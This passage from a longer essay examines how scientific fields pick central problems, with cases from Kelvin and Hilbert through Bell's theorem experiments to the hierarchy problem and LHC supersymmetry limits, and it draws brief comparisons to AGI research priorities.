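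Kelvin's success is evidence that an expert can pick out serious problems in advance, but not that a field gains by agreeing on them. When he reprinted the lecture in 1904, it met with what one historian calls "polite indifference". According to Passon, even the Michelson–Morley experiment played no essential part in the origin of special relativity. People remember the lecture because both clouds turned out to be important. Other physicists must have named problems that came to nothing, and without a count of those it is hard to judge how impressive Kelvin's two out of two is.

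### Mercury's orbit

Kelvin's subject was heat and light, so he had no reason to discuss gravity. Yet astronomers had known for decades that Newton's theory of gravity could not fully explain Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement, but in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that some was left over. Later astronomers put the remainder at about 43 arcseconds a century, or just under one degree in 8,000 years.

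Astronomers took the discrepancy seriously but expected an ordinary explanation. In 1846 Le Verrier had used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune close to that position. To explain Mercury's motion, he similarly proposed an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. Observers searched for the planet, which they called Vulcan, but never found it. Other astronomers suggested dust near the Sun or a tiny change to Newton's law. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the missing 43 arcseconds from his new theory of gravity, general relativity, without adjusting anything to fit.

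In 1900, Mercury and the Moon were both straying from their predicted positions. Mercury's orbit turned out to require a new theory of gravity. The Moon's discrepancy arose because astronomers were using the Earth's rotation as their clock, and the Earth does not turn at a perfectly steady rate. A committee in 1900 could have listed both problems as unsolved, but it would have had no good way to tell that Mercury's belonged at the top.

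### The equality of the two masses

General relativity also explained why gold and wood fall at the same rate, a fact that hardly anyone had considered a problem. In Newton's physics, a body has two kinds of mass. Its inertial mass, *m*<sub>i</sub>, determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass, *m*<sub>g</sub>, determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body therefore accelerates at (*m*<sub>g</sub>/*m*<sub>i</sub>)*g*, where *g* is the strength of the gravitational field. Gold and wood fall at the same rate only if the ratio of the two masses is the same for both, and Newton's theory doesn't require that.

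Newton tested whether gravity accelerates all materials equally. He hung two identical wooden boxes on eleven-foot threads, filled one with wood and put an equal weight of gold in the other, and watched them swing together for a long time. He did the same with silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat. In the late nineteenth century, the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös showed that any difference between materials was no more than a few parts in a billion. Physicists had measured the equality with great care, but they accepted it as a given. Einstein made it the basis of general relativity, in which gravity is part of the geometry of space and time and bodies must fall alike whatever they are made of.

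Lightman and Gingerich use the equality as one of five examples in *When Do Anomalies Begin?* (1992), which argues that scientists recognize some anomalies only after a new theory has explained them. They call this "retrorecognition". Kuhn had described discovery as starting with the awareness of an anomaly, but in these cases the awareness came after the explanation. Another example is the backward motion of the planets. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn appear to move backward across the sky only when they are opposite the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the center, had to build this coincidence into his system separately for each planet. In Copernicus's system it follows from the geometry, because the planets appear to go backward when the Earth overtakes them. Gemma Frisius, an astronomer of the generation after Copernicus, was the first person known to have complained about the coincidence.

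Lightman and Gingerich's most recent example suggests one reason this happens. In 1969 the physicist Robert Dicke pointed out that the early universe's energy of expansion and its gravitational energy must have matched to about one part in 10⁵⁹. Otherwise, the universe would by now have collapsed or thinned out far more than it has. Few cosmologists thought this needed explaining until 1981, when Alan Guth proposed that a brief burst of very rapid expansion would have produced the match. The cosmologist Charles Misner recalled that he had not taken the problem seriously before then because he "couldn't see how to play with those equations". A list limited to problems with a reasonable way to attack them, as Hamming required, would have left out Dicke's problem for twelve years.

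Retrorecognition makes it harder to draw up a list of priority problems, but the evidence for it has limits. Lightman and Gingerich chose five cases that fit and did not try to estimate how common such cases are. They also accept that scientists recognize some anomalies quickly. When Ernest Rutherford found that alpha particles sometimes bounce back from atoms, it was soon clear that the existing model of the atom was in trouble. Dicke's problem is a debatable example, because some cosmologists denied that it was a scientific problem, and Guth's theory did not persuade all of them.

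Individuals can also notice what their field overlooks. Newton was puzzled by the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. In 1911, four years before he completed general relativity, Einstein complained that the foundations of physics did not include the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate. He used this puzzle as a guide to the theory. Physicists surveyed in 1911 would probably not have ranked it near the top, but a funder who let Einstein choose his own problem would have supported the right work.

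Adding every unexplained fact to the list would not help either, because before a theory exists, a coincidence and an important clue can look alike. For example, the Sun and the Moon look almost exactly the same size from the Earth, and as far as anyone knows this is a coincidence. It is better to spend some of the money on people whose problems are not on the list, without expecting to know beforehand which of them are right.

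### Hilbert's problems

Hilbert's list had far more influence than Kelvin's. Most of Hilbert's problems were not widely known before he published them, and mathematicians then worked on them for a century. His student Max Dehn solved the third problem within the year. In 1966 Paul Cohen received the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, for his work on the first. Most of the many lists mathematicians have published since Hilbert's have attracted much less work, so his reputation and choice of problems must have mattered as well as the format.

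The third problem shows why mathematics suits a list. Hilbert asked whether any solid with flat faces can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into any other such solid of the same volume. Dehn proved that the answer is no, and mathematicians could see that he had settled the question even if they didn't share his methods or like his answer. The tenth problem asked for a procedure to determine whether any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no such procedure can exist. Hilbert had expected one, but he had stated the problem precisely enough for others to prove him wrong.

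Some of the other problems were less precise, and these have caused more trouble. The fourth, on the foundations of geometry, is too vague to say whether it has a solution. The thirteenth can be read in two ways, though it looks exact. It asks whether certain equations of the seventh degree can be solved by combining functions of only two variables. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold settled this for continuous functions, but Hilbert seems to have meant algebraic functions, and that version is still open. The sixth problem asked for a rigorous set of axioms for physics. Axioms written soon after 1900 for the physics of the time would have formalized theories that relativity and quantum mechanics were about to replace.

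The eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis was a central problem in the strict sense because a great many other results hold only if it is true (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026).

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement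 at the top of the file. Somebody also has to check that this statement is the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out. The two communities did this check, and according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), independent tools matched the statement to the version in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.

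Mathematicians could thus agree that the problem was solved before any human fully understood the solution. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The results that depended on the hypothesis are now secure, but mathematicians also wanted the new ideas they expected a proof to require. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that this was part of why mathematicians prized the problem. They still have to extract those ideas from the proof. A precise problem on a list can be solved without immediately teaching people everything they hoped to learn from it.

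### Which list do AGI's problems resemble?

Few problems in AGI research are as precise as the Riemann hypothesis. In continual learning, for example, researchers don't agree on how much a system should learn after release, how quickly, or how much it may forget in the process. They can choose a task and a passing score, but a system may pass without the ability they had in mind. Hilbert's thirteenth problem had a similar ambiguity, even though it was about functions, which are much easier to define than abilities.

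Reliability looks more like Kelvin's second cloud. Researchers can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but they disagree about whether the cause is the basic design of LLMs or something that more training will fix. Kelvin had a theory that predicted 7*R*/2, so a measurement of 5*R*/2 meant that one of its assumptions had to be false. AGI researchers have no comparable theory to predict how reliable a model of a given design should be, so a high error rate is weaker evidence against the design.

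If AGI's problems are mostly of this kind, a shared list should describe failures and leave their causes open. Suppose a committee in 1900 had listed Kelvin's second cloud as a gap between the predicted and measured heat capacities. Kelvin, Rayleigh and Einstein could all have worked on it. If the committee had listed Kelvin's diagnosis instead, it would have paid people to look for mistakes in the proof of a theorem that was not at fault.

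AI may also change which problems remain on such a list. Systems like Claude have become very good at problems whose answers a computer can check, but Understanding AI raises the possibility that this skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. In that case, AI would tend to solve the precise problems on an AGI list first, leaving the field with those that have no agreed test.

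## Quantum foundations: a question most physicists treated as settled

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light that physicists worked out in the 1920s, usually gives only the probability of each result of a measurement. A photon that meets a polarizing filter at 45 degrees to its polarization has a 50% chance of getting through, and the theory describes the photons that will pass and those that won't in the same way. Perhaps nothing decides the result beforehand, or perhaps the photons differ in properties that the theory leaves out, which physicists call hidden variables, and these fix the result.

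Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg thought quantum mechanics was complete, while Einstein thought something was missing. A mix of Bohr's and Heisenberg's views became known as the Copenhagen interpretation. By the 1950s most physicists believed the theory's founders had settled the question. This looks like premature consensus, meaning agreement reached before anyone has the evidence to distinguish between the rival answers.

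### Von Neumann's proof and Hermann's objection

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what seemed to be a proof that hidden variables could not underlie quantum mechanics. In *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, the physicist David Mermin (1993) explains the flaw using the spin of a particle such as an electron. Along any direction, a measurement of spin gives +1 or −1 (in suitable units). Let *A* be the result along one direction and *B* the result along a second direction at right angles to it. Nobody can measure both at once. Quantum mechanics also has a quantity *A* + *B*, and measuring it requires a separate experiment with the apparatus pointing halfway between the two directions. That experiment always gives +√2 or −√2 (about ±1.41).

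If hidden variables fixed all these results in advance, *A* and *B* would each be +1 or −1. Their sum would be −2, 0 or 2, never 1.41. Von Neumann required the hidden value for the sum to equal the sum of the hidden values for *A* and *B*, so he concluded that there were no hidden variables.

But the values need not add up for each electron. A hidden-variable theory must reproduce the averages, and those do add up. In a large batch of electrons that would all give +1 along the halfway direction, *A* and *B* each average about 0.71, and *A* + *B* averages about 1.41.

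The mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann made this objection in 1935. She wrote that the addition rule holds for a whole batch but need not hold for a part of the batch that shares some undiscovered feature. Assuming that it does means assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann was trying to prove. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored her objection for about thirty years and kept citing the proof. Mermin writes that generations of graduate students were "beaten into submission" with the proof. AI researchers were later put off neural networks in much the same way.

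Some philosophers of physics think this account is unfair to von Neumann. Jeffrey Bub, and Dennis Dieks in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), argue that he used the addition rule to define what a sum of two such quantities means, not as an assumption that could be false. Mermin and Schack reply in *Homer nodded* (2018) that another of his assumptions already supplied a definition, so the addition rule was a real and unjustified restriction. Whichever side is right about von Neumann's intentions, physicists used his result to dismiss theories that it didn't exclude.

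Hermann's obscurity is weaker evidence that physicists were closed-minded than it may appear. She published in the journal of a small philosophical school, and her objection took up one short section in small print. Few people seem to have studied von Neumann's proof either. The physicist John Bell, who later made the same objection independently, first had to ask a German-speaking colleague what von Neumann's book said, because there was no English edition.

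### Bohm's counterexample

In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory. It revived Louis de Broglie's 1927 idea that particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. The theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, so von Neumann could not have shown that such theories were impossible.

Bohm did not persuade leading physicists. Wolfgang Pauli called his hidden variables "artificial metaphysics", and Heisenberg wrote of an "ideological superstructure". The historian Olival Freire, who quotes both in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* (2006), thinks Bohm unintentionally helped his critics. Bohm's results did not conflict with the standard theory or make new results easier to find, and he defended his approach largely on philosophical grounds. A widely used 1958 textbook said that no further experiment could decide the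 controversy and that it therefore belonged to the philosophy of science.

Physicists already had a shared measure of success, agreement with experiment, and by that measure the two theories were tied. Many physicists treated the question as one they need not ask, when they could reasonably have called it open.

### Bell's inequality

Bell said that in 1952 he "saw the impossible done", and he wanted to know what was wrong with von Neumann's proof. When he went to Birmingham to study under Rudolf Peierls, he offered to give a talk on either accelerators or the foundations of quantum theory, and Peierls chose accelerators. Bell returned to the foundations about ten years later, while on leave from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

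He then wrote two papers. In the first, he identified von Neumann's mistake and pointed out that Bohm's theory has the odd feature that the setting of one piece of apparatus can affect a result far away. In the second, dated 1964, he showed that any hidden-variable theory that reproduces all the predictions of quantum mechanics must have this feature.

The argument concerns entangled photons, pairs whose measurement results remain correlated however far apart they are. The simplest version comes from a 1969 paper by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. One photon flies left and the other right, and each meets a polarizer that sends it one way (scored +1) or the other (−1). The left polarizer has two possible settings, which give results *A* and *A*′, and the right polarizer has two, which give *B* and *B*′.

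Suppose that hidden variables fix all four results when the pair sets out, and that neither polarizer's setting affects the distant photon. Then for each pair, consider

*AB* − *AB*′ + *A*′*B* + *A*′*B*′ = *A*(*B* − *B*′) + *A*′(*B* + *B*′).

If *B* and *B*′ are equal, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, it is the other way around. The total for every pair is either 2 or −2, so the average over many pairs, which physicists call *S*, must lie between −2 and 2. Nobody can measure all four results on one pair, but experimenters can estimate the average of each product from a different set of pairs.

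Quantum mechanics predicts a larger number. If the left polarizer is set to 0° or 45° and the right one to 22.5° or 67.5°, three of the four combinations are 22.5° apart. At that angle, the photons give the same result about 85% of the time, so the average product is 0.85 − 0.15, or roughly 0.71. The fourth combination, 0° and 67.5°, gives −0.71, and the formula subtracts it. *S* is therefore four times 0.71, or about 2.83.

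Bell had turned a supposedly philosophical question into one that an experiment could answer, but hardly anyone noticed. Freire found that only three papers had cited Bell's theorem before Clauser and his colleagues took it up in 1969. One was Bell's own, and the other two missed the point. Prejudice can't be the whole explanation, since Bohm and de Broglie, who had the most reason to care, also failed to see the theorem's importance at first.

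### The experiments

Clauser had just finished his doctoral research when he proposed a test of Bell's limit in 1969, hoping to overthrow quantum mechanics. Shimony put the odds against that at a million to one. In 1972 Clauser and Stuart Freedman, a graduate student at Berkeley, published the first result, based on 200 hours of counting photon pairs from calcium atoms. It violated Bell's limit and agreed with quantum mechanics.

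At Harvard, Holt and Francis Pipkin did a similar experiment with mercury and got the opposite result. They suspected an error, partly because quantum mechanics had been so successful everywhere else, but they could not find it and never published. Clauser repeated their experiment and again found agreement with quantum mechanics. In 1976 Edward Fry and Randall Thompson in Texas confirmed this with a new kind of laser, which cut the counting time to 80 minutes. In this case, trust in the accepted theory led physicists to the right conclusion about the Harvard result.

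In France, Alain Aspect and his colleagues published three more accurate tests in 1981 and 1982. In one, they measured *S* as 2.697 ± 0.015. Quantum mechanics predicted 2.70 for their equipment, and Bell's limit was 2. In another, they switched the polarizer settings while the photons were in flight, to rule out any influence between the settings through an unknown signal slower than light, and the results again violated Bell's limit.

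Physicists could no longer easily believe in hidden variables that act only locally. Bohm's theory survived because its hidden variables can act at a distance. Bell died in 1990, and in 2022 Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their experiments with entangled photons (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2022).

### Who was discouraged, and how

Freire calls the people who worked on these questions "quantum dissidents". They disagreed about the right interpretation, but all thought the foundations still contained good physics. In *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (2022), he writes that the work seriously harmed some of their careers.

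Clauser is the clearest case. He wanted to adapt an earlier experiment by Eugene Commins, a Berkeley physicist, who dismissed the idea as worthless. *The Laureates of the Nobel Prize in Physics 2022. Some personal memories* (2023) recounts that Clauser could go ahead only because Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate, gave him a job that was half radio astronomy. Richard Feynman told him to come back when he had found an error in quantum theory's predictions. Clauser later looked for a permanent post but never got one. His former adviser had written letters warning departments that such experiments were "junk science".

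Funders and advisers also discouraged experimenters. Fry's first application to the National Science Foundation failed because, as he remembers it, the reviewers thought the agency should not waste money on fruitless pursuits. When he applied elsewhere, he presented testing Bell's theorem as only one of several uses for his equipment. When Aspect described his plans to Bell, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent job, which he did.

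Much of this comes from the physicists' own recollections decades later, although some letters from the time support Clauser's account. Jobs in American physics were also very scarce in the early 1970s, so he might have struggled anyway. Harvard was friendlier. Costas Papaliolios tested a hidden-variable theory there in 1967 and became a tenured professor in 1971, and Holt met indifference but no hostility. The author David Wick asked several of the people involved whether the work had harmed their careers, and each said no. Bohm did lose his position at Princeton, but after he refused to name names to a congressional committee investigating communists, and before his theory appeared.

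*Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, and its sister journal published several papers on Bell's theorem in the 1970s, including Freedman and Clauser's result. Popular accounts that say *Physical Review* banned papers on quantum foundations are therefore exaggerated. Its editor, Samuel Goudsmit, did publish an editorial in 1973 against long, vague papers on fundamental theories, but he did not mention quantum foundations. In a 1976 letter, he wrote that most papers on the interpretation of quantum and relativistic phenomena belonged in specialist journals.

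Teaching may have affected more people than hostile colleagues did. In the 1930s, American courses on quantum mechanics spent a lot of time on what the theory meant. Enrollments grew rapidly after the war. Kaiser (2020) examined surviving lecture notes in *Quantum Legacies* and found that classes three times as large spent one-fifth the share of their time on conceptual puzzles. Thirty-three American textbooks from 1949 to 1979 contained 6,261 homework problems, and only about 10% of them asked students to discuss anything in words, which is harder to grade than a calculation. When enrollments collapsed around 1970, essay questions returned to textbooks and examinations.

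Berkeley also dismissed a young theorist in the early 1950s because his work on quantum field theory did not yield suitable thesis topics for its more than 200 graduate students. The department head thought it was too early to say whether the work was important. Kaiser's evidence is a correlation, but it suggests that a problem can disappear from a field without anyone deciding it is unimportant.

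### Was it a reasonable bet?

Physicists who ignored the foundations developed the transistor, the laser and the modern theory of particles without having to decide what the equations meant. Kaiser insists that the postwar courses were not a "dumbing down", since ordinary students learned to solve problems that would have stumped leading physicists a decade or two earlier. Renato Renner, who works on quantum foundations, says in *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of a *Nature* article, that "We wouldn't have a quantum computer if everyone was like me".

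Before 1964, physicists also had no good way to attack the question, so by Hamming's standard it was not yet an important problem, however deep it was. A committee that ranked problems by whether an experiment could settle them would have left it out with good reason.

This justifies most physicists' choice to work on something else, but not the obstacles that others put in Clauser's way. Kitcher's point about neglected approaches also applies to neglected problems, since the first few people to work on one may add the most. The first test of Bell's theorem took half of one postdoc's time and one graduate student, and physics had enough people for many projects of that size.

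The consensus was therefore only partly premature. Physicists were right to expect that quantum mechanics would pass Bell's test. They were wrong to think that von Neumann had ruled out hidden variables, and from 1952 they could have seen this from Bohm's theory. They were also wrong to think that no experiment could bear on the question, but until Bell's theorem no one, including the dissidents, knew how one could.

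### What the delay cost

Thirty-one years passed between Hermann's objection to von Neumann's proof and Bell's. Not all of them should be counted as lost, because finding the flaw in the proof is much easier than finding Bell's inequality, and Bell needed the example of Bohm's theory to find the inequality. Still, Shimony called Bell's theorem "elegant but not very difficult", so someone might well have found it in the 1950s if more people had been looking.

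The delay in testing the theorem is easier to estimate. In 1967 Commins and Carl Kocher measured pairs of photons from calcium atoms, but only with their polarizers at 0° and 90° to each other, where quantum mechanics and local hidden variables do not conflict. They did not know about Bell's paper. With better polarizers and different angles they could have tested his theorem, so not knowing about it delayed a test by perhaps five years. Earlier tests would have been harder. Physics Today's *The Quantum Dissidents*, a review of a book by Freire, reports that people in the field credit its revival mainly to suitable instruments becoming available, which suggests that neglect was not the only cause of the delay.

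Treating the question as settled may have done the most harm in quantum information, the use of quantum effects to compute and to send secret messages. Entanglement is central to this field, and *"Philosophysics" at the University of Vienna* (2021) describes how research on foundations largely merged into it from the 1990s. Kaiser, in *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, gives some of the credit to a group of underemployed physicists in Berkeley who began meeting in 1975 to discuss quantum foundations. The historian Silvan Schweber was more guarded in his 2011 review of the book, writing that Kaiser "would like to have us believe" that the group contributed to a sea change.

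In a 1982 paper on simulating physics with computers, now a founding text of quantum computing, Feynman derived a result much like Bell's. Two years later, Aspect closed a talk at Caltech with an evasive passage about whether quantum mechanics posed a "real problem", then revealed that Feynman had written it. Feynman laughed, and later praised the talk.

Nobody can say how much sooner quantum information would have developed if physicists had taken the foundations seriously in 1952, because the field also needed ideas from computer science and equipment that did not yet exist. Neglecting the foundations plausibly delayed the field by some years, but any estimate of the cost in dollars would be guesswork.

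### Physicists still disagree

In 2025 *Nature* asked researchers which interpretation of quantum mechanics they favored. It emailed more than 15,000 people whose recent papers involved the subject, invited those at a centenary meeting as well, and received just over 1,100 replies. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Scientific American's reprint gives these shares:

| Favored interpretation | Share |
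|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Epistemic (the theory describes knowledge, not reality) | 17% |
| Many worlds (every possible result happens, in different branches of reality) | 15% |
| Bohm's theory | 7% |

Only 24% of respondents thought their favorite interpretation was correct. The others considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances. Copenhagen was least popular among people who had done research on foundations or philosophy, at 20%. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports a diversity of views at every career stage, so the disagreement is not generational. At the meeting, Zeilinger said "There is no quantum world", and Aspect, his fellow 2022 laureate, replied that he disagreed.

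Physicists thus did a century of successful research with a theory whose meaning they never agreed on. They now come much closer to agreeing that the question is worth asking. Of the respondents, 86% saw value in trying to interpret the mathematics physically or intuitively, and 58% expected experiments to help decide between the options. Almost half thought that physics departments gave too little attention to quantum foundations, while 5% thought they gave too much.

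## Particle physics: an agreed central problem and a panel that ranks projects

From about 1980, many particle physicists came to see a question about the Higgs boson as the central problem of their field, and they spent decades trying to solve it. Particle physicists in the United States also set priorities formally, through a panel that ranks proposed experiments for the government. The panel's rankings are an agreement on how to spend a budget, which is different from agreeing on a central problem.

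### The hierarchy problem

The Standard Model of particle physics describes every known elementary particle and every force except gravity. Experimenters found the last of these particles, the Higgs boson, in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's proton collider. The boson has a mass of 125 GeV, about 133 times that of a proton. Gravity should become important in particle collisions only near the Planck scale, an energy of about 10¹⁹ GeV. The hierarchy problem is to explain why the Higgs mass is so far below the Planck scale.

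Quantum theory makes the gap puzzling. The Higgs boson interacts with short-lived "virtual" particles, and these interactions change its mass. Symmetries keep such corrections small for the other particles in the Standard Model, but not for the Higgs. Peskin (2025), in *What is the Hierarchy Problem?*, gives a formula for the quantity *μ*², which determines the boson's mass:

*μ*² = *μ*²(bare) − (3*y*²/8π²)Λ² + smaller terms of the same kind.

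Experiments imply that *μ*² is about −(100 GeV)², or −10⁴ GeV². The bare value is a number that physicists choose to make the total come out right. The next term is the correction from the top quark, the heaviest known particle, and *y* is the strength of its interaction with the Higgs, which is close to 1. Λ is the cutoff, the energy at which the Standard Model stops being accurate and some other theory takes over. Because the correction grows with the square of the cutoff, it soon becomes enormous:

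| Cutoff Λ | Top-quark correction | Size relative to *μ*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) | 4 × 10⁴ GeV² | 4 |
| 10 TeV | 4 × 10⁶ GeV² | 400 |
| 10¹⁹ GeV (Planck scale) | 4 × 10³⁶ GeV² | 4 × 10³² |

If the Standard Model holds up to the Planck scale, the bare value and the corrections have to cancel to about 32 digits. *Rare and Experimentally Challenging Supersymmetry Signatures* (Jeanty and Lee, 2026) also gives one part in 10³², using a rougher estimate.

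No law of physics forbids such a coincidence, but naturalness is the requirement that a theory work without one. According to *The Practice of Naturalness* (2019), the idea became popular after papers by Leonard Susskind, Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman between 1979 and 1981.

Peskin's reason for caring about the problem makes it central in the strict sense. The Higgs could be a single elementary particle, one of a larger family or a composite of smaller particles. Each possibility leads to different explanations of why quarks and neutrinos have the masses they do, and why the universe contains more matter than antimatter. Until physicists know what the Higgs is, they will struggle to choose between these explanations.

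### Why many expected supersymmetry

The favorite solution was supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a partner whose spin differs by half a unit. The partners' corrections to the Higgs mass have the opposite sign, so the large terms cancel without tuning. If the symmetry were exact, the partners would have the same masses as the known particles, and experimenters would have found them long ago. The symmetry must therefore be inexact and the partners heavier, which leaves part of the correction uncancelled.

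The remaining correction grows roughly with the square of the partners' masses, so their mass acts as the cutoff in the table. The theory would need little tuning if the partners were at 1 TeV but a lot if they were at 10 TeV. The top quark's partner, the top squark, matters most because the top quark makes the largest correction. The LHC could reach masses of about 1 TeV, so many theorists expected it to find supersymmetric particles.

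Supersymmetry also offered a possible explanation for dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity affects galaxies. The lightest partner particle could be stable and nearly invisible. In simple versions of the theory, about the right quantity of these particles would have been left over from the early universe to account for dark matter. Physicists called this coincidence the "WIMP miracle", because such candidates are known as weakly interacting massive particles.

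There were warning signs and dissenters. Physicists had widely expected LEP, the collider that CERN ran from 1989 to 2000, to find evidence for supersymmetry, but it found none. In *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era*, Giudice (2017) recalls a breakfast in 2003 at which the experimenter Fabiola Gianotti asked what the LHC would discover, and the theorist Guido Altarelli replied that it would find nothing except the Higgs.

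### What the LHC found

So far, Altarelli has been right. *Supersymmetry, Part II (Experiment)* (D'Onofrio and Moortgat, 2025) reviews the searches and reports no significant excess over Standard Model predictions. The table shows how heavy the partners must be, at 95% confidence and under favorable assumptions.

| Hypothetical particle | Partner of | Masses excluded up to |
|---|---|---|
| Gluino | the gluon, which carries the strong force | 2.35 TeV |
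| Squark | one of the lighter quarks | 1.7 TeV |
| Top squark | the top quark | 1.31 TeV |
| Chargino | a mixture of W and charged Higgs particles | 1.12 TeV |
| Slepton | the electron or a similar particle | 0.7 TeV |

The gluino limit comes from *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025), the squark limit from Greco's *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (2026), and the top squark limit from the Particle Data Group (2024). The last two are from *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states* (2026), which the CMS collaboration released in November. CMS and ATLAS are the LHC's two general-purpose detectors.

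These limits depend on the model used to calculate them. The simplest supersymmetric version of the Standard Model has 105 additional parameters, far too many to scan, so experimenters use simplified models with only a few particles and one way for them to decay. D'Onofrio and Moortgat warn that the resulting limits are approximations, since most are calculated by assuming that a particle always decays in the chosen way, and many by assuming that the lightest partner has no mass. In the November search, the top squark limit fell to between 500 and 540 GeV when the lightest partner was only 80 to 170 GeV lighter than the top squark, because the visible debris then looks much like that from ordinary collisions.

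The assumptions can also make the limits too weak. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) estimates that if gluinos are up to about three times as heavy as squarks, existing data rule out squarks up to masses above 2.4 TeV. Supersymmetric models also can't easily avoid the limits by having an unstable lightest partner, which would remove the missing momentum that most searches look for. *Reinterpretation of searches for supersymmetry in models with variable R-parity-violating coupling strength* (2026) combined thirteen ATLAS searches and found that, in one model, gluinos must be heavier than 1.8 TeV however quickly the lightest partner decays.

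According to Giudice, the limits already implied tuning at about the percent level in the simplest models by 2017. They have risen only slowly since. *Search for direct pair production of top squarks in pp collisions* (2026) added two years of ATLAS data at slightly higher energy and raised the mass limits in one channel by about 10%. Supersymmetry could still remove nearly all of the original problem, because tuning of one part in a hundred or a thousand is very mild compared with one part in 10³². But it has not delivered the fully natural theory its supporters wanted.

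### Was naturalness a good guide?

Giudice, a theorist at CERN, had helped to devise a standard measure of tuning, which made his change of mind somewhat significant. He wrote that for several decades naturalness had motivated most efforts to go beyond the Standard Model. He now saw the start of a crisis in Kuhn's sense, in which physicists would have to reconsider their guiding principles as well as their models. But he didn't think the failed searches had made the problem go away.

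He took comfort from the Michelson–Morley experiment, another null result. *A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy problem* (2025) makes a similar comparison, suggesting that naturalness may apply to the Higgs in an unexpected way, as relativity did to light. The comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because Einstein doesn't seem to have needed the experiment, and a null result can show that a theory is wrong without pointing to a better one.

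The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks the problem may never have been real. In *Screams for Explanation* (2018), she argues that a number can be improbable only relative to a probability distribution, and nobody has one for the laws of nature because we observe only one set of laws. Physicists usually assume that, in suitable units, any value between −1 and 1 is about equally likely, which makes a near-perfect cancellation look very improbable. Under a much narrower distribution, the same cancellation would look ordinary. She concludes that without a reason to prefer one distribution, arguments from naturalness are "merely aesthetic criteria".

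Her historical example is an old objection to Copernicus. If the Earth moves, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year, but no one could see this shift. Copernicus's supporters had to say that the stars were enormously far away, which critics found absurd. But the critics knew nothing about how stars are distributed and had assumed that the distances to the stars should resemble those between the planets.

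The two also disagree about the principle's record. Giudice credits naturalness with three earlier successes, including the charm quark, which theorists predicted in 1970 and experimenters found in 1974. Hossenfelder accepts the charm quark but says that physicists recognized the other two problems only after they had found the particles that solved them. If so, those two are cases of retrorecognition, and one correct prediction is a weak basis for choosing a field's central problem. She also counts two failures besides the Higgs. One is the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, which is far smaller than naturalness would suggest.

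Some defenders argue that the natural theories are still viable. Jeanty and Lee compare the prospects for supersymmetry at the TeV scale to "the chance of rain on a dry but still cloudy afternoon". They point out that particles have sometimes been found at about ten times the energy that a simple naturalness argument suggested. *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry – really?* (2025) describes calculations in which gluinos and top squarks can weigh several TeV with little loss of naturalness. In these models, only the Higgs's superpartners have to be light, below roughly 200 to 400 GeV, and the LHC tends to miss them.

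Peskin has a better answer to Hossenfelder. He says the size of the cancellation "misses the essential physics question" of why *μ*² is negative. If it were positive, the Higgs field would be zero in empty space and could not give other particles their masses. The Standard Model does not explain the sign, so physicists put it in by hand. They can look for an explanation without deciding whether any number is improbable.

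However, Peskin's version of the problem is less useful for planning experiments. Physicists expected new particles near 1 TeV because of the argument about tuning. Without that argument, they still have a good question but no firm reason to expect an answer at any particular energy. Peskin notes that many theorists now deny having predicted new particles at the LHC, and says that he is not one of them.

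Particle physicists had agreed on a central problem without agreeing on what it was. Peskin calls it the question with "the least consensus" in particle physics. *Electroweak hierarchy from conformal and custodial symmetry* (2025) says that the Standard Model alone has no hierarchy problem, which arises only if there are other, much higher energy scales. Physicists also had not agreed on what would count against naturalness. Hopes of finding evidence for it moved from LEP to the LHC, and some have since moved to a future collider. A field that adopts a central problem could avoid some of this by writing down beforehand which results should lower the problem's priority.

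### What the consensus steered

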